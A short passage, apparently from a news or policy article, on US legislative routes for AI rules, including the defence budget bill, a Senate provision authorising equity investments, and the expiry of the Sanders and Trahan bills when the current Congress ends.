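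Wiblin considers that bill a promising route for AI rules because presidents are reluctant to veto the defence budget. It can also include measures that bring the state closer to ownership. In June the Senate's version included a section authorising equity investments, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The Sanders and Trahan bills will expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
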